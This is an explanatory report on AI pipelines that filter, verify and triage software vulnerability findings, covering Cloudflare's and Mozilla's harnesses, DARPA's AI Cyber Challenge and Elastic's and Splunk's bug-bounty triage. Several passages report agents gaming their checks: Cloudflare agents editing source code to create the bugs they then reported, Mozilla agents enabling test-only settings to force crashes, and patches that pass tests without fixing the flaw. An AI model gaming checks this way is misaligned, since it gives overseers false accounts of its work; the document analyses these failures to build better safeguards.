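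The OWASP Benchmark's test programs contain plenty of flaws, but they are short and artificial, and they include hints. One safe value is the text "moresafe". In another case, SWE-agent dismissed an alarm partly because a helper function was labeled a safe source. In real code such a label could be wrong, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) observes that evaluations of these pipelines don't isolate how a model treats correct and incorrect evidence. Success on the benchmark doesn't always carry over to real projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score fell from 0.91 on the benchmark to 0.37 on OpenVuln, where it kept every real flaw but dismissed only eight of the 35 false alarms.

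The C and C++ alerts in the table come from real projects, and Xiong and Zhang chose versions from after the model's training cutoff so that it couldn't have memorised the fixes. The agent lost only one real alert out of 28, which is impressive. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that a variable was unused. The agent could settle those by searching for the variable's name, and an unused variable is rarely a security flaw anyway. Agents may do worse on alarms that require reasoning about what an attacker can do.

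Tencent's alarms are probably the closest to what a company's developers see every day, but Du and colleagues left out alarms with incomplete code and alarms the reviewers couldn't agree on. Some of these were probably hard. When they include the discarded alarms, the share of false alarms rises from 76 to more than 90 per cent. The alarms that no technique classified correctly were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with more nested conditions.

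Accuracy is a particularly misleading measure for data like this. LineVul, an older classifier the researchers included for comparison, dismissed every alarm. It therefore removed all the false alarms and found none of the real bugs, but its accuracy was still 76 per cent.

### Leaving the verdict to a static analyser

Li and colleagues tested filters on harder code, Android kernel drivers. Of the 200 warnings they used, 40 pointed to real bugs. Their model, GPT-5.5, was newer than those in the other studies. Filters that let the model decide dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs.

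One bug in these drivers shows how a convincing dismissal can be wrong. The code rejects any number above 16, then uses the number as a limit while it writes to a list with 16 slots. A reviewer who reads those lines concludes that the check makes the write safe. But the user supplies the number as a 64-bit value, which can be negative. A negative number passes the check, and the code then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which discards the upper half. Some negative numbers become 17, and the program then writes past the end of the list. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

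In the researchers' own system, EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that recreates the context of the suspicious line, rather than deciding whether the alarm is false. A precise static analyser then checks this program for every value the input could take. EVIDENT removes the alarm only if the analyser can rule out the error, and keeps it if the analysis fails or is inconclusive.

The model could still make the same mistake in another form, by writing a program that only allows inputs from 0 to 16. The analyser would then correctly find no error in a program that no longer matches the driver. EVIDENT therefore checks whether the model has narrowed the range of inputs or skipped steps of the data-flow path, and sends the program back if it has. These checks catch common errors but don't prove that the small program is faithful to the driver.

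With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and lost none of the 40 real bugs. The filters that let the model decide were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they removed more false alarms. A team that chose a filter by accuracy would therefore pick one that hides at least a quarter of the real bugs.

This seems the best approach for memory errors, but it wouldn't help with flaws like the one in the invoice page, which an analyser can't recognise without a specification. It also leaves people to review more than a third of the false alarms.

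### What does one lost flaw cost?

Du and colleagues found that the model took between 2 and 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents per alarm. At that price, the filter's value depends on how much human time it saves for each real flaw it hides.

In the Tencent data, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 removed about 24 false alarms for each real bug it dismissed. At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, this saves developers four to eight hours per missed bug, compared with two to four hours with GPT-4o. The time saved may justify missing a bug that makes an advertising server restart once a month, but it almost certainly doesn't justify missing one that lets an attacker take over the server, since the clean-up alone would take longer.

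When a larger share of alarms are false, the filter removes more of them for each real flaw it loses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alarms are false, and the filter still removes 94 per cent of them and keeps 88 per cent of the real ones. It then removes about 70 false alarms per lost flaw, which saves 12 to 24 hours of review. Half the programs in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable, so the agent removed only about four false alarms for each flaw it lost. That ratio is a poor guide to results on a scanner whose alarms are mostly false.

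All this assumes that people would otherwise read every alarm, as Tencent's developers do, but many teams can't. A team with time for only 100 of those 1,000 alarms would find about ten real flaws if it picked alarms at random. The filter leaves 142 alarms, 88 of them real. Reading 100 of those would turn up about 62 real flaws, six times as many, even though the filter hides 12.

A team can get most of this benefit without deleting any alarms by using the model's verdicts to decide which ones people read first. Real flaws that the model mistook for false alarms are then at the bottom of the list, where someone can still find them. The model's explanations also help with the alarms it doesn't remove, cutting the time a reviewer needs from about 10 minutes to about three, according to Du and colleagues.

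Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest running an aggressive filter first and a more cautious one after it. That would save some work, but it can't recover real flaws that the first filter discarded. For a team that wants to delete alarms automatically, the type of flaw matters more than the order of the filters. Xiong and Zhang advise against unconditional deletion, and their figures support automatic deletion at most for injection flaws, where the agent lost between 0 and 2.4 per cent of the real ones in the types they list. For weak encryption or hashing, a person should check every alarm the model marks as false, and for the rest someone should recheck at least a sample.

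## How is an AI-found flaw verified before a person sees it?

An automated pipeline can check a finding by asking another model whether the flaw is real, or by running the software to see whether the flaw occurs. Most filters that researchers have tried on scanner alarms use the first method, and many dismiss real flaws. Teams that use AI to search for flaws on a large scale now ask for findings to be checked by running the software wherever possible.

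### An opinion or a run

A language model's opinions about suspected flaws are unreliable partly because vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 functions, ten of which are vulnerable. A model that recognises all ten and wrongly accepts only 2 per cent of the others passes on about 200 false alarms, so roughly one finding in twenty is real. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, reported that simply asking a language model whether a flaw is real gives very high false-alarm rates, but allowed that this might change as models get better at verifying their own work. The alternative is to make the model supply evidence and have ordinary code check it.

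Evidence of a memory error is easy to check. AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test version of a C or C++ program, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program with a report when anything touches one. Given the malicious image, libmural would write the second row of pixels into such a zone. Whether the program stops does not depend on how persuasively the detector described the flaw.

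A run still depends on a person or model choosing the input, the software version and its settings, and deciding what counts as a failure. Most mistakes in execution-based pipelines come from these choices.

### A pipeline in eight stages

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company searched more than fifty of its own code repositories for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) described a larger version of the system that has the same eight stages and covers 128 repositories.

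In the first stage, recon, agents read a repository and write a document that explains how to build the software, where outside data enters, and which parts trust each other. They also draw up the first list of tasks. The pipeline has about ten built-in classes of attack, and the recon agent can add others that suit that code.

In the hunt stage, each agent gets one class of attack and a hint about where to look. For libmural, an agent might look for integer overflow in the code that reads image headers. About fifty agents run at once. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a per cent of a 100,000-line repository before it runs out of room for text. The agents can also compile and attack parts of the software in a sandbox, which Cloudflare says improved quality the most.

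A hunter can't file a finding until it has stated who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses. This removes findings like "a user who can write to the database can write to the database". A confirmed finding also needs a proof of concept, written as a test, and a proposed patch.

An ordinary script first checks that the files cited in the finding exist and that the test and patch are at least well formed. An AI agent then rereads the source code and tries to disprove the finding.

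For the gapfill stage, Cloudflare divides each repository into cells, each combining an area of the code with a class of attack, and sends hunters back to the thinly covered ones. Without this, the model tends to return to the kinds of attack that have already worked. The dedupe stage merges findings with the same root cause, such as one report about libmural's multiplication and another about the write that follows from it.

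Tracing applies to flaws in shared libraries. For each repository that uses the library, a separate agent consults an index of functions and decides whether outside input can reach the flaw there. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage because it identifies which flaws an attacker can use.

In the May version, the feedback stage turned reachable flaws into new hunting tasks in the affected repositories. By June, the tracer created those tasks itself, and the feedback agent instead rewrote waiting prompts based on failed validations and superficial runs. An agent wrote the reports in May, but a script that uses no model now writes them.

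### Why the validator cannot submit findings

A hunter is poorly suited to checking its own findings because its prompt asks for flaws. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. Cloudflare also tunes its hunters to over-report, since several small flaws can combine into a serious attack. A different prompt therefore tells the validator to refute the finding.

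Cloudflare recommended in May that the validator also use a different model. The June version runs discovery on one model and passes the surviving findings to a second system, which uses another model to judge them again. Cloudflare calls the second model an unbiased third party, which overstates its independence because models from different vendors often make the same mistakes.

The validator can't submit findings of its own, so it can contribute only by finding errors in the hunter's. If it could report new flaws, it would have the same incentive as the hunter to produce findings, and those would need a validator too. One small drawback is that a validator that notices a second flaw nearby can't report it.

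The pipeline also checks whether a flaw is real separately from whether an attacker can reach it. Cloudflare found that models answer each question better alone because each is narrower than the two combined. The questions also require different information. An agent can confirm libmural's overflow by reading one function and running one file, but it needs to see the programs that call the library to determine whether an attacker can exploit the overflow. If the agent had to give a single verdict, an unfamiliar program could lead it to dismiss a real flaw, leaving other programs that use the library exposed.

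### What the pipeline's numbers leave out

By June the discovery pipeline had produced these totals:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

The validator's rejection rate fell from 40 to 11 per cent, while the share of findings that Cloudflare regards as high quality rose from 35 to 58 per cent. Cloudflare attributes this to better information from the recon stage. However, a validator that had started accepting too many findings could produce the same figures. To tell which explanation is right, people need to recheck samples of what the validator accepts and rejects.

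Cloudflare does not publish separate results for gapfill, tracing or feedback, even though tracing is supposed to matter most. It is therefore unclear how many flaws the extra passes add, how many library flaws turn out to be unreachable, or whether the rewritten prompts help. Cloudflare also does not report how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers later judged to be wrong.

It also gives no estimate of how many real flaws the pipeline misses, on the grounds that nobody has a list of every flaw in a code base. That is a fair reason, and repeated runs keep finding new bugs. With the original single-session version, one run found only about half of what several runs found together. But a team can plant known flaws and count how many survive each stage, which would at least show where the pipeline loses them.

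### Firefox and the crash test

In early 2026, people still did this checking by hand. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in the JavaScript engine of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, three Anthropic researchers validated it before filing a report. Assigning three experts to each flaw is reasonable for a handful of flaws but not for hundreds.

Mozilla then built its own pipeline on top of its existing fuzzing systems. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The new pipeline requires a test case that anyone can rerun.

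*How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes Mozilla's process, based on an interview with Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead. A model first scores each source file on how likely it is to contain a memory error and how easily a web page can reach it. An agent then takes one of the top files and is told in its prompt that the file contains a security bug. It writes a web page intended to trigger the bug, opens the page in a version of Firefox with AddressSanitizer, and tries again if nothing happens. The agent took fourteen attempts to trigger a 15-year-old bug in the code for the `<legend>` element, which labels a group of form fields.

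Telling the model that a file definitely contains a bug keeps it trying. It would invent a bug if its opinion decided the matter, but a finding doesn't count until Firefox crashes. The test also partly establishes whether the flaw is reachable, because when the proof of concept is an ordinary web page, triggering the flaw shows that a web page can reach it.

A separate verifier agent then checks how the first agent obtained the crash. If the finding passes, a patching agent proposes a fix, and the harness rebuilds Firefox with the fix and reopens the same page. Finally, the patch goes through Mozilla's normal human review. In one case the patch was correct for the place that crashed, but an experienced engineer noticed the same mistake in several related places and wrote a broader fix. The automated retest couldn't have shown that the broader fix was needed, because it only repeats the original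 crash.

Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its April 2026 releases fixed 423 security bugs, including these 271, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside reporters supplied 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, split roughly equally among Mythos Preview flaws fixed in other releases, flaws that other models found with the same pipeline, and flaws found by methods such as fuzzing.

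### How a real crash can be a false alarm

Grinstead told Help Net Security, in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, that the pipeline had produced fewer than 15 false alarms in total. Most arose because the agent had changed a precondition to make the test succeed, for example by turning on a setting that exists only for testing or calling a private interface. Firefox did crash, but not under conditions that an attacker could count on. Mozilla updates the harness whenever it sees a new workaround of this kind.

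The pipeline produced fewer than 15 false alarms. Mozilla doesn't give the total number of reports, but roughly 345 of April's fixes came from the pipeline. If the false alarms come from about the same period, they make up at most around 4 per cent of its output.

The figure depends partly on Mozilla's standard for counting a flaw as real. If AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, and generally doesn't build a working attack to check. This saves time and avoids wrongly dismissing flaws that are merely hard to exploit. But it also means that Mozilla counts some bugs as real that no attacker could ever use, which a stricter standard might count as false alarms.

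Cloudflare had a cruder version of the same problem with agents. Some edited the source code until their exploit worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that didn't demonstrate a flaw, such as one showing that a function for executing commands executes commands. Cloudflare therefore requires proofs of concept to work on the unmodified code.

Mozilla needs a more complicated rule. Firefox displays websites in a restricted process, called a sandbox, and a more privileged parent process has access to the rest of the computer. When Mozilla tests whether an attacker could escape the sandbox, it assumes the attacker can already run any code inside it. The agent may therefore rewrite Firefox's source, provided that the changed code runs only in the sandbox.

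Other changes are legitimate because they simulate something that could really happen. In one Firefox report, the agent intercepted the browser's requests for internet addresses to imitate a malicious server. In another, it altered the colour picker to imitate a user choosing a colour, which a test can't otherwise do automatically. Turning on a setting meant for testing is different because an attacker can't expect it to be on.

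AddressSanitizer reports the crash in all these cases. The verifier agent has to decide whether the conditions were fair. This again relies on a model's judgment, but on a much narrower question than whether the code is vulnerable.

### A contest with known answers

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

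DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA says they patched 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws and about 80 per cent of the 54 found. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 previously unknown flaws, 12 of them patched.

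Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, and not all of the flaws needed AI to find. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone could trigger 34 of the 63 flaws. The organisers excluded five projects from scoring because the projects had no ready-made way to feed inputs to the code. So the contest favoured flaws that running the code can confirm, and its results provide little evidence about other kinds.

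The organisers knew where the flaws were, so the final also shows how execution checks can reject real ones. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each test 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid proof. Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was an arithmetic overflow. AddressSanitizer checks for memory errors and doesn't report arithmetic overflows, so this flaw required UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Several teams had included that tool, but only the system from Trail of Bits, a security company, handled the flaw correctly.

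A failed test is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. This was also clear when the organisers sent the teams 13 static-analysis reports, eight real and five false. Systems that relied on proofs could confirm a report by triggering the flaw, but they could not show that a report was false, and one mistakenly matched its proofs to two false reports. Systems that asked a model for a verdict could answer all 13; one got ten right and another got nine. Those scores are mediocre, but these systems could at least reject false reports, which are most of what a triage team sees.

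Patches are even harder to check by running them. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers examined patches by hand after the competition because a patch could stop the crash and pass the project's tests without being correct. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI patching agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent.

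Some of those patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without repairing the cause. One patch to an image library removed the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, though 16 and 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong. These experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a test can still only catch changes in behaviour that it covers. Mozilla's retest has the same limit.

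### Flaws that a run cannot settle

Vo points out that most teams have no signal as clear as AddressSanitizer's for the problems they care about. Their pipelines need a specification instead, and Ghanem notes that checking only the code and its tests will not catch an error in the specification.

Design errors, for example, may not cause a crash during testing. Mozilla fixed a flaw that let a compromised website process send any image to the privileged parent process for decoding. The flaw would become dangerous if combined with a hypothetical vulnerability in the image decoder. Until someone found such a vulnerability, the decoder could open every test image without crashing. The mistake was that the parent process trusted data from a process that an attacker might control. Recognising this took a judgement about trust that Mozilla describes as difficult to automate.

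Execution can help check access rules if someone sets up the test properly. Dolan-Gavitt recommends planting a hard-to-guess string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, such as a database or an administrator's page. If the agent returns the string, it has found a vulnerability. For the invoice page that shows customers each other's bills, a team could put the string in one customer's invoice and log the agent in as another customer.

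But whoever plants the string has to know who is allowed to read it. If the company's accountants may see every invoice, an agent that finds the string while logged in as an accountant hasn't shown a flaw. The method also catches only unauthorised reading. An employee who approves their own expense claim breaks a rule without reading anything secret, so the test would need to check the approval itself, and its author would need to know the rule exists.

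Flaws that depend on several services are hard to verify because testing each service alone can't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Suppose the photo site's upload service rejects oversized images and passes the rest to a second service, which uses libmural to make thumbnails. An oversized malicious image crashes the thumbnail service when a tester sends it there directly, but the upload service would have rejected it. An attacker could still exploit the flaw if another route, such as an old import tool, skips the size check.

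To settle that by execution, the team would need a working copy of all the connected services with their real settings, or permission to attack the live system. Cloudflare lets its agents request whatever they lack, and they have made 25,472 requests, for things such as virtual machines and production configuration files. To make the final judgement on whether a flaw matters in production, an agent reads the company's configuration, internal wiki and tickets. Its answer depends on the quality of those documents, which won't mention an import tool that nobody recorded.

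## How does an AI triage pipeline decide what to hand to a person?

Companies also have to check reports from strangers. A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers to report flaws in a company's software. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, runs its programme on HackerOne, a platform that receives these reports and passes them on. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, published in August 2026, the company received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so triaging them all by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

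Elastic now has Claude analyse each report first, at a cost of roughly $2. Every report that reaches this pipeline still goes to a person, so the AI's decisions mostly affect the report's status and what comes with it. The engineer may get a recommendation that two AI reviewers agree on, or a report on hold with the reviewers' disagreement attached.

### The platform's gate

HackerOne's AI agent reviews the report before Elastic's does, usually within 5 to 15 minutes of submission. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes three outcomes. The agent can forward the report to HackerOne's validation team or leave it to a human intake analyst. If it has enough information and confidence, it can also act alone, by asking the researcher for more details or by closing the report as a duplicate, spam, not applicable or informative. Elastic's pipeline receives only the reports that HackerOne's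 agent marks for validation.

HackerOne's agents now process close to half of reports this way, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operation, claims that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but gives no error rates. Elastic's statement that a human makes the final call on every report can therefore only be true of reports that get past HackerOne's agent.

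If the researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person at HackerOne reviews it. This safeguard is useful because the researcher may know that the flaw is real, and it works even if the agent did not flag the report as uncertain. But a discouraged researcher may not comment, and anyone can use a model to write an objection in support of a worthless report.

HackenProof, which serves cryptocurrency projects, leaves even more to AI. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that it triages 70 per cent of submissions with no human involved and wants to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2026. HackerOne also offers its customers a more cautious tool, described in its *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, that recommends closing a report but leaves the decision to a person.

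### One report through eight stages

In this invented example, a researcher reports a flaw in `_reindex`, an Elasticsearch command that copies documents and can fetch them from another server. The administrator keeps a list of servers Elasticsearch may contact. Using an ordinary account, the researcher got Elasticsearch to contact a machine that wasn't on the list by writing an address in an unusual format. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them, perhaps to machines they couldn't reach themselves.

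The researcher titled the report "Critical: full cloud takeover" and explains that an attacker could go on to steal the credentials for the company's cloud account. The researcher hasn't tried that step. Claude takes the report through eight stages:

1. It summarises the claim, including the product, the version and the supposed impact.
2. It asks whether this is a security problem at all. `_reindex` contacts other servers by design, and Elastic's triage rules treat that as a flaw only if someone bypasses a control or triggers a request that they have no right to make. The researcher bypassed the list, so the report survives.
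3. It asks who the realistic attacker is, whether they already have equivalent access, and whether the attack needs a non-default configuration. Here an ordinary user gains access to a new machine, but only if an administrator has enabled copying from other servers. Claude rates the flaw "constrained", the middle category between "exploitable" and "theoretical".
4. It checks that Elastic still maintains the product and version, because Elastic's bounty rules exclude older ones.
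5. It scores the severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The researcher claimed 10. Claude arrives at 5.8 because the report shows only limited access to information, but it copies the researcher's claim that an attacker needs no account.
6. It works out whether an automatic test could reproduce the flaw, and which Elastic products the test would need.
7. It recommends reproducing the flaw. It could also have accepted the report as theoretical, rejected it or asked for more information.
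8. It rereads its analysis for signs that it adopted the researcher's wording or severity, and compares the recommendation with similar past reports.

Elastic considers the third stage the most important. Much of the knowledge built into the pipeline, however, is in rules that apply only to Elastic's products. Under these rules, for example, a single request that crashes a server by exhausting its memory is a valid bug, but flooding a server with thousands of requests isn't. About 40 per cent of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding. The pipeline also uses the share of past reports that Elastic accepted in each category, which ranges from less than 10 per cent to more than half, and requires stronger evidence where the share is low.

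### The second review

Claude then reviews the original report again under a separate set of instructions. This second reviewer can't see the first analysis until it has formed its own assessment, including a severity score. It then checks whether the attacker is plausible, whether the first analysis applied Elastic's rules correctly, and whether that analysis repeated the researcher's claims without examining them.

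The reviewer returns one of three verdicts. "Agree" leaves the analysis unchanged. "Adjust" corrects a detail. In the `_reindex` report, for example, correcting the claim that no account is necessary lowers the score from 5.8 to 5.0. "Disagree" stops the pipeline and sends the report to an engineer with both the analysis and the objections. That would happen if the first analysis had dismissed the report because `_reindex` contacts other servers by design, but the reviewer had noticed the bypassed list.

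In Elastic's tests, the second review caught problems such as inflated severity and overlooked rules in roughly 15 per cent of cases. But it isn't very independent, because both reviewers are Claude and work from the same report and rules.

### Reproduction and the human decision

Because the analysis recommended reproduction, the pipeline starts Elasticsearch on a fresh virtual machine and runs the researcher's steps in a sandbox. Elastic keeps this machine separate from the one that analyses reports because a stranger wrote the steps. If Elasticsearch contacts the unlisted machine, the test confirms the bypass but not the possible cloud takeover. HackerOne's reproduction agent couldn't have settled this case because it handles only flaws that an attacker can trigger without logging in and returns "inconclusive" for the rest.

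Elastic confirms about half of the reported flaws it tries to reproduce. Many of the others fail because the researcher used an old, unpatched version, and some turn out to be intended behaviour. Elastic says in one place that it runs these tests on about 30 per cent of all reports, and in another that it runs them on about 40 per cent of those that pass analysis. These figures are inconsistent, because analysis rejects roughly 70 per cent of reports, so the second figure would be only about 12 per cent of the total.

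In either case, the pipeline doesn't run tests for reports that the analysis rejects, so if Claude mistakes a real flaw for a feature, the pipeline skips the check most likely to correct the mistake.

The pipeline posts its analysis, the second review and the test results as an internal comment on HackerOne. An engineer reads the comment and decides what to do. For the `_reindex` report, the engineer opens an issue for the developers and tells the researcher that the takeover is unproven. The pipeline can't contact the researcher or open an issue by itself.

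Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report, the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". This is true only if the reviewer notices the system's mistakes. The system is meant to let an engineer decide in a few minutes instead of 30 to 60 minutes, which may not be enough time to discover that a well-argued case for rejection is wrong.

### How good is 85 per cent agreement?

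Elastic compared the pipeline's recommendations with its engineers' decisions on 764 past reports. The two matched on 85 per cent of the reports and differed on about 115. Most reports to the programme are invalid, however, so rejecting every report would also score well, as it did for LineVul on Tencent's alarms. If the engineers had accepted only 15 per cent of the reports, rejecting all of them would also have matched 85 per cent of the engineers' decisions.

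Elastic doesn't publish its overall acceptance rate, but a rough value follows from its other results. It tuned the triage rules on a sample of 300 reports, and five rounds of changes raised accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent and precision from 52 to 68 per cent. If the scoring was a simple accept or reject, the figures are related as follows:

accuracy = (1 − share the engineers accepted) + share the system accepted × (2 × precision − 1)

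The first term is the score for rejecting every report. Each correct acceptance raises that score and each wrong one lowers it, so at 52 per cent precision the gains and losses almost cancel out. Rejecting everything would therefore have scored between 73 and 75 per cent on this sample, about the same as the first version of the system. This means the engineers must have accepted between 25 and 27 per cent of the reports.

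With 26 per cent, the final results on the sample would look like this:

| | Reject everything | Elastic's system after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports accepted | 0 | 57 |
| Valid reports rejected | 78 | 21 |
| Invalid reports accepted | 0 | 27 |
| Invalid reports rejected | 222 | 195 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 84% |

"Valid" here means only that an engineer accepted the report. The system rejects 216 of the 300 reports, or 72 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that Elastic gives separately. The tuned system is better than rejecting everything, but its recall is between 68 and 77 per cent across the possible acceptance rates, so it would still reject 23 to 32 per cent of the reports that engineers had accepted.

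The 764 reports may have had a different mix, which could make the 85 per cent more or less impressive. Elastic also doesn't say whether it excluded them from tuning. It used its whole history of 3,317 reports to find mistakes, and it put some past reports into the prompt as examples. Testing the system on reports that helped to shape its rules would make it look better than it is.

The first 300 reports made Elastic's system look more accurate than it was. On the full history, it accepted more invalid injection reports than expected and was too strict on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The reports that now pass HackerOne's gate may be harder still, because its agent removes obvious rejections. Past reports presumably included many of these, which were easy to classify.

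Even perfect agreement with the engineers wouldn't show that the system was correct. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounty reports fail, found that researchers with better reputations tend to get more favourable outcomes in borderline cases. A system that copies past decisions can copy this preference. Elastic found that the acceptance rates for each category improved accuracy more than any other change. Those rates help the system predict what an engineer would decide, whether or not the engineer was right. If Elastic's engineers used to dismiss one type of flaw too readily, the system would learn to do the same, which would raise its score.

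Results on new reports would be more informative, though someone would also need to check the rejections. In August, when the pipeline had been running for several weeks, Elastic promised detailed figures once it had enough data. It had not added them to the article by late October 2026. Elastic reports 92 per cent accuracy for a different set of AI agents, but those sort alerts from its security monitoring, not bug bounty reports.

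### Anchoring on the report's wording

Elastic believes the most common cause of wrong triage, by both people and AI, is anchoring, which here means judging a flaw by how the report presents it. In over 30 per cent of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the report's language without independently verifying it. Elastic added checks for this to both reviews but doesn't report how often it still happens.

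Trusting a well-written report used to be fairly sensible because, as the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes, good writing often came with careful analysis. Now a model can produce the writing without the analysis. Researchers also have a reason to exaggerate a vulnerability's severity, since their reward usually grows with it.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) measured the effect on severity scores. They gave eight language models 240 reports from the Huntr bounty platform for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a score. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for just under 50 per cent of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39 per cent. Every combination scored at least 45 per cent of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised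 more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

Feng and colleagues traced the errors to three causes. The models treated what an attacker might do as something the report had shown. They confused the amount of damage with a separate CVSS question, whether the attack crosses into a system under different authority. They also filled gaps in the report with the worst case. A low score is particularly hard to reach because it means nothing worse is possible, and a report rarely shows that.

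The models were mostly old, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. Feng and colleagues also gave a stronger model a report that someone could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred a complete account takeover, which the researcher had never claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. When the report separated the researcher's claims from the observed effects, the same model gave 4.2, closer to the score in the US National Vulnerability Database. They tried this on only four reports, and the two published human scores disagreed on three of them.

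Elastic hides the first analysis from the second reviewer so that the first model's conclusions don't influence it. But the second reviewer still starts with the original report, so the researcher's conclusions can. Both reviewers could read "full cloud takeover" and each overrate the `_reindex` flaw. A better test of anchoring might give one of them only the observed facts and the steps to reproduce them. Telling a model to distrust reports can go too far, as Elastic found with cross-site scripting.

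### When both reviewers are wrong

Elastic writes that its system handles most reports and that the remaining 15 per cent go straight to people, a figure that comes from comparing the system's decisions with ones engineers had already made. A new report has no engineer's decision to compare against, so the pipeline can detect only whether its two reviewers disagree, not whether the report belongs to that 15 per cent.

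For example, suppose each reviewer makes the wrong accept-or-reject decision on 20 of 100 reports, and 12 of those mistakes are the same. The reviewers disagree on 16 reports, which go to an engineer even though the first reviewer was right on 8 of them. The 12 shared mistakes reach the engineer with a recommendation that both reviewers support. If both reviewers mistake the `_reindex` bypass for a normal feature, the engineer sees two analyses in favour of rejection and no test result.

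### Splunk's evidence rules

The triage system at Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems and security, also stops when there isn't enough evidence. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes how the system can call a report confirmed, a duplicate, a false positive or a problem with the customer's configuration. When validating code, two AI reviewers work separately, on different models if available, and the system compares their findings only after both have finished. It posts no verdict if the reviewers still disagree or if proof is missing.

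The rules are strictest where a mistake would hide a real flaw. The system must show that two reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation before it calls one a duplicate. It needs evidence from the documentation, the source code, the configuration or a test to dismiss reported behaviour as intended. Elastic's published rules include no equivalent requirement for rejections.

This could catch some mistakes that the reviewers share. If both mistook the `_reindex` bypass for a feature, they would need evidence that Elasticsearch is supposed to let an ordinary user contact an unlisted machine, and there isn't any. But they might cite the manual page that explains how `_reindex` contacts other servers. The page is accurate but doesn't address the bypass, and a model that has already confused the bypass with a feature may well accept the page as proof.

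Splunk lets its system post a verdict to the internal ticket automatically when the evidence is complete. People still decide on bounties, talk to researchers and review the evidence. Nitu reports that the system proposed a verdict up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which takes two or three hours for an ordinary report. After hundreds of test runs over two months, the system no longer differed from human reviewers in the ways it had earlier.

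Nitu refuses to give an accuracy percentage without a defined test set and known answers. That is more careful than quoting a number with no context, but it gives outsiders even less to judge by than Elastic's 85 per cent figure. Nitu tracks changed verdicts and reopened cases but doesn't publish the counts or say how often missing evidence stops the system. Elastic and Splunk both have a commercial interest in these accounts. Elastic runs its pipeline on its own workflow product and wanted to be that product's first customer, and Splunk sells AI tools for security teams.

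Either company could measure its wrong rejections by having engineers fully triage a random sample of rejected reports without seeing the AI's verdict. Elastic's pipeline would have rejected about 970 reports even if all 1,390 had reached it, and rechecking one in ten of those would take 49 to 97 hours every six months. If one rejection in ten is wrong, as the reconstructed figures suggest, the sample would contain nine or ten valid reports. Another 85 or so would remain in the unchecked rejections, but Elastic would know roughly how many there were and which rules to look at first.

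## How is a confirmed flaw ranked and escalated?

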